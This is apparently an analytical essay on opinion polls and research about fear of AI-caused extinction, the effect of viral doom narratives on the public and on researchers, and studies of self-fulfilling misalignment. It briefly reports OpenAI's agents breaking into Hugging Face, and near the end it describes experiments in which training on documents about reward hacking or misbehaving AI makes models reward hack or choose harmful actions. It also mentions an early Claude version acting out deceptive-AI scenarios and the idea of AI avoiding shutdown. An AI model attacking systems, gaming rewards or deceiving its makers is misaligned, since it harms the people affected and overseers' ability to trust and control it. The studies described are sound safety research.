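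The 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is higher partly because the question was easier to agree with. It asked about future systems that could threaten survival, and 35% were only somewhat concerned. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Some of the fear in these polls is therefore about terrorists or governments using AI, rather than a loss of control.

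The October poll used stricter wording. Its sample was also better, because Ipsos recruits its panel by random selection instead of letting people sign up. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs and 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. The extinction figure was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans.

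That 33% is close to the 37% in Politico's poll who saw a significant risk or near-certain destruction. Fear might have held steady for a month, but the questions differ too much to be sure. Nobody seems to have repeated one of the September questions yet, so it is unknown whether the concern lasted.

### Afraid, but with other priorities

People who think AI may kill everyone don't necessarily consider it a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues.

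That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. About one in eighteen of the other voters also put AI in their top two. Rounding makes both estimates rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made surprisingly little difference to people's priorities. Most voters who prioritised AI therefore had some other reason.

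The article's title is harsher than the result. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care because those problems affect her now and a politician might do something about them. She may also think extinction is likely only in the distant future. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

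The poll took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon's thread, so the 6% may be out of date. By late October AI had become an important issue in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* ("Two-thirds of Americans reject new data centres"). Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from President Trump's support for data centres. This is evidence that AI matters more to voters than it did, but the disputes in the article are mostly about buildings and electricity.

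### What can viral works take credit for?

The best-known earlier case is the statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Shortly afterwards, YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. 17% chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. No other cause on the list had risen since 2022. The share who wanted the government to prepare for threats from AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%.

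The statement was front-page news and may well have contributed, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter asking for a pause also appeared in the fifteen months between the two British polls. The American series has polls much closer to the statement, in April and November 2023, and concern fell from 46% to 43% between them. Fear might have jumped in June and faded by November, but there was no lasting rise.

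Britons had also changed their minds less than you might infer from the 17%. AI had moved up their list of things that might end humanity, but they were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. About one in ten expected one in both polls.

It is even harder to tell whether Coxon's thread raised fear of extinction, because no poll from just before it matches the ones that followed. Even a post with 169 million views might change opinion too little for a poll of 2,000 people to detect. Suppose 50 million American adults saw it and the share of them who feared extinction rose by 5 points as a result. The national figure would then rise by about 0.9 points. The thread's total effect may have been larger, because news coverage reached people who never saw it, but that coverage also included other people's warnings and accounts of the Hugging Face attack.

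One of Quinnipiac's questions allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Neither the attack nor the thread seems to have shifted that opinion much. But someone can grow more afraid of extinction and still find AI useful in daily life.

Fear of losing work was growing well before September. Pew found that the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Almost all the increase came from Democrats, whose share rose 17 points. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had already reported in March that 70% of Americans expected fewer job opportunities. CBS News found that people who think AI will take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, so job fears may make warnings about extinction easier to believe. However,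 YouGov found that fear of extinction rose in spring 2025 even though the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% the previous August to 31%.

Data centres add to the hostility, but they are a poor explanation for fear of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the two as "distinct channels of opposition", and the October poll supports this. Two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, but only one-third saw a high risk of extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk also opposed data centres, half of the opponents would need some other reason, such as higher electricity bills.

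Experience with chatbots might also make people more pessimistic about AI. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that Americans had grown more pessimistic as more of them used it. But in June 2025, people who used AI at least weekly were much more hopeful than others about its effect on society, with 51% expecting a positive impact and 27% a negative one. Frequent users were nonetheless more likely to be concerned about extinction in April 2023, at 63% compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Age may explain much of that gap, since younger people tend to use AI more and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned.

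### From opinion to action

Most Americans already wanted stricter AI rules before the September warnings. In a survey of 1,099 people that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This answer is more convincing because the question mentioned a drawback, though few respondents would notice slower development.

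Support for a pause depends on the choices a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured carrying on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. Some people who would choose a pause over carrying on evidently prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one.

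By contrast, adding arguments to the question made little difference in 2023. YouGov randomly asked people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with technology leaders' fears included, and 60% with their critics quoted as well. With only about 330 people per version, these differences could be due to chance. The first poll, just after the open letter, had found 69% support.

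Many people who want AI development to slow down also want America to stay ahead. CBS News found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, and very few want to stop development altogether. IRTAFAX reports that nearly half of Trump's voters would accept risks to keep America from falling behind. These wishes are compatible if China slows down too, but a politician who reads only one of the poll questions could claim public support for either slowing down or speeding up.

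Far fewer people have acted on a fear of extinction from AI than have reported it in surveys. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and more than 100,000 people signed it. Even if all of them were American, they would be only about one in 2,650 US adults. A few people have gone much further. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, who runs The Inside View, did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

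Politicians have an easier time drawing attention to the subject. A week after Coxon's thread, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Their appearance together shows that opposition to AI crosses party lines, but not how many voters would follow them. Weekly records of donations to safety groups or letters to members of Congress would be better evidence of whether the thread moved people to act, but no such records seem to be public.

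### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most extreme act anyone has blamed on AI doom narratives is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in 2026. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" for the attack. The most specific evidence of a link is that a Substack account in the accused man's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

If the account is his, he knew the argument that AI will kill everyone, so it's plausible that it influenced him. Someone who believes a company is about to kill his family has a more urgent motive than someone who dislikes its products. But the posts alone can't show that the book led him to violence, because he might have been violent already and found a cause that suited him. Court records can establish what a person did and what he wrote beforehand, but seldom what he would have done if he had never read about AI. The accusation against him also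 doesn't prove that he did what he is accused of.

People who warn about AI can reply that they ask for laws and treaties, and that burning one executive's house would not stop his company or its competitors. No individual attacker could bring about the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Those who warn about AI can also point out that violence is rare. If 17% of American adults believe that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, as Politico's poll found, that is about 45 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

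The rarity of violence is good evidence against the claim that the belief makes people dangerous, but it is less reassuring to a company worried about its staff's safety. If one in ten million of those believers turned violent, there would still be four or five attackers. With an audience that large, it matters more how a warning describes the people who build AI, and whether it gives frightened readers something lawful to do. People can take both precautions without playing down the danger they see.

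## Have viral works changed what researchers pay attention to?

AI researchers are a tiny audience compared with the public, but they decide what to build and which dangers to study. A viral work might draw newcomers into AI safety, change what established researchers believe, or change what they study and say in public. One of these effects can happen without the others, as when a researcher who has worried about AI for years starts saying so publicly.

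### How people find their way into the field

The closest large surveys, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ask people how they first heard of the effective altruism movement. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of it from someone they knew, 13.5% from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. In the 2024 survey, the figures were 17.9%, 15.8% and 12.7%.

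Few of the books were about AI. Of the 111 people who credited a book in 2024, about half named William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* or Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, which are about giving to charity. About five named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction in which Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. The true number is higher, because other people chose LessWrong as their answer and then mentioned the story. The story mainly teaches habits of reasoning, so readers it led to AI safety didn't necessarily start out afraid of AI.

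Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare, so these surveys are only a rough guide to AI safety. In 2020 the donor Open Philanthropy surveyed a narrower group, people who were doing or considering work on humanity's long-term future, which includes AI risk. LessWrong and the Harry Potter story had introduced a somewhat larger share of this group, but personal contact was still the most common route. Another person played a part in 79 of 217 first encounters.

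Surveying only people who joined a field tends to exaggerate the effect of a book or video, because some of them would have joined anyway. Thirteen of the 217 mentioned, without being asked, that they had found two parts of this network independently, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, so they would still have found one if they had missed the other. The surveys also leave out anyone who read the same book and was put off. If 100 people in a field credit a book, but 60 of them would have arrived within a few years without it and it drove away 10 others who would have joined, the book added a net 30 people.

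The error can also run the other way. Someone who answers "a friend" may have a friend who was won over by a book.

Such surveys can't yet show much about recent works. The typical respondent in 2020 had first encountered these ideas in about 2015, and the advisers who suggested people for the survey seem to have taken two to four years to notice them. Anyone who entered the field because of *AI 2027* may not appear in one for some time.

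### Did established researchers become more worried?

Two AI Impacts surveys offer a rare comparison of AI researchers' views before and after ChatGPT, the open letter asking for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. In the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% both times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey.

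Researchers did come to expect faster progress. They first gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, then moved that date to 2047. They seem to have reacted more to what AI could do than to warnings about it. But people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% even when many individual answers change.

Some researchers think the question was a bad one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He objected that the question never specified how extinction would happen or what the imagined AI could do. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider extinction a real concern. Van Erven's objection is a good reason not to treat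 5% as a forecast, but it matters less when comparing the two years, since both groups answered the same vague question.

Many researchers may never have taken in the arguments. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Most doom narratives depend on this idea. A third of the experts were equally unfamiliar with the AI alignment problem. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence; in the detailed results, that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

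Field's evidence that this unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field also ran a small experiment on whether reading about the danger changes experts' minds. Each participant rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Two of the texts were widely read warnings. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) covers several technologies, and *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes superintelligence arriving within years. The other two were an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a Wired article about AI that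 didn't mention extinction.

Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change could have been due to chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid account was not clearly more persuasive than the Wired article. One participant complained that the reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected a large change in opinion but not a modest one.

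### The 3% who named extinction

In April 2026 *Nature* highlighted a finding that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Intelligibberish's headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), turns this into the different claim that only 3% worry about it at all. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", so a researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance but worries more about disinformation at the next election would not be among the 3%.

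The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered in their own words a question about their greatest worry. The team sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
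|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

More researchers named hype as their main worry than named extinction. But the ranking depends on how answers are labelled, as much as it does in counts of news articles. The last five rows all concern losing control of AI, and together they make up at most 12% of answers, which would put them at the top of the table. That is a high estimate, because some of those answers concerned present-day systems and a single answer could count twice. Combining rows also raises the share for other worries, with nearly a quarter of answers mentioning some form of misuse or careless use.

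The survey ran in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show what researchers thought when *Nature* wrote about the break-in. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of the answers as the team's main coder. She thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream, based partly on the finding that academics and industry researchers named the risk equally often. But an even spread in 2024 doesn't show that the worry had grown, which would be easier to judge with an earlier survey for comparison.

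Researchers' expectations of the technology made a larger difference. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 5% of them worried most about extinction or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to name hype as their main worry.

### Experts and the public

Researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But when given a list of harms, both groups most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime.

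*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public who rated short scenarios about AI's future. The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgement, so the groups might disagree about AI even if they agreed on the size of each danger.

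Fear of extinction is harder to compare because the question for the public named extinction and the one for researchers didn't. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 47.9% of Americans surveyed in 2023 agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, far above the 3% for researchers. In the same survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5% agreed with both statements.

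In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public worried about AI getting out of control, while the people on the list talked more about regulating it. Moreira and colleagues suggest that this talk may deflect attention from making money. But they took the influential figures' views mainly from published interviews and the public's from answers to a study, so some of the gap may exist because people speak more carefully on the record.

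### Money and papers

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is probably the best example of a popular warning leading to research. Its largest effect on research may have come through Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter that August and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July, the institute awarded about $7 million of it to 37 of the nearly 300 teams that had applied.

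Even in this case, the book was only part of the cause. Musk had warned about AI in a television interview a few weeks before the book came out, and he had already invested in DeepMind, whose progress alarmed him. Some of the 37 teams would presumably have done similar work with other funding.

Counts of papers are harder to interpret because AI safety research was already growing fast before most of the viral works existed. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown's CSET, found about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. The yearly number more than quadrupled over that period, which ended just as ChatGPT came out. A rise after any one viral work could therefore be the same trend continuing.

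A better measure is safety's share of AI research. Suppose safety papers rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year after a famous book, while all AI papers rise from 50,000 to 80,000. If safety had kept its 2% share, it would have reached 1,600 papers, so only 400 of the extra 1,000 need another explanation. The book could be one, but safety researchers also have more to study as models become more capable, and companies hire them to make products reliable. Researchers may also relabel existing work when a subject becomes fashionable.

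Comparing the growth of safety research with that of research on bias or privacy would help show whether viral works drew researchers' attention, because those subjects also grow with AI but gain little from stories about extinction. The comparison still couldn't separate the effect of a book from that of an alarming incident in the same year. Nobody seems to have published a count that isolates the effect of a particular doom narrative.

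Public campaigning can also take time away from research. *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) reports that Nate Soares, who runs a research institute, was by then focusing much more on "awareness raising" than on research. He was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so in his case the move away from research produced the book.

### What researchers say in public

The clearest change is that more people inside AI companies speak up. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, had more than 1,000 signatures. The companies had also grown, but by far less than the roughly 77-fold increase in signatures.

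Signers of the first letter accused their own employers of silencing criticism, which takes more nerve than asking the US government to support tools for slowing down, as signers of the second did. It is also safer to be one of a thousand names than one of 13. So the numbers show that voicing concern publicly had become much more acceptable inside the companies, but not that it had become 77 times as common.

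Jacob Coxon didn't post his thread until September, so it can't have caused the letter. *AI 2027* and other works may have prepared some of the signers, but the signers also had the attack on Hugging Face to react to, and they could see for themselves how quickly the models were improving. A survey asking signers when they first became worried would help separate these causes.

Paul Christiano, like several Anthropic researchers, spoke up after the thread. According to Axios, he wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment. He had published a 22% estimate for AI takeover more than three years earlier, so although the thread may have prompted him to speak, he already took the risk seriously.

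### When AI models read the stories

Researchers have also begun to study doom narratives because language models learn from them. The internet text used to train a model includes many stories, essays and jokes in which an AI deceives its makers. When the model later generates what an AI would say or do, it might draw on those examples, a problem researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of a behaviour makes the behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers wrote one set of documents saying that Anthropic's model Claude often does this and another saying that it rarely does. Neither set included demonstrations. Models trained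 on the first set became more likely to reward hack. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious behaviour, though some subtler effects remained.

Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues went further in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. The team trained some on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly, and others on extra documents about systems that behave well. They then gave each model descriptions of situations and had it choose between a safe action and a harmful one.

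Without any extra documents, the model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI cut that to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate, but by much less. The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the training that turns a model into an assistant.

These results support the view that what models read about AI affects how they behave. They are weaker evidence that existing doom narratives have made models dangerous. The researchers generated the extra documents for the experiment, and the models received them in a much higher concentration than they would find memes and novels on the internet. A model picking at random between two actions would choose the harmful one half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model's confusion. Choosing a harmful action in a described situation is also different from carrying it out with real tools.

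Anthropic found a related problem outside such an experiment. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes an early version that sometimes responded as though it were in a fictional scenario from the company's own research on deceptive AI. Transcripts from that research had got into its training data. A company can filter out such texts or add better examples without anyone having to stop publishing warnings.
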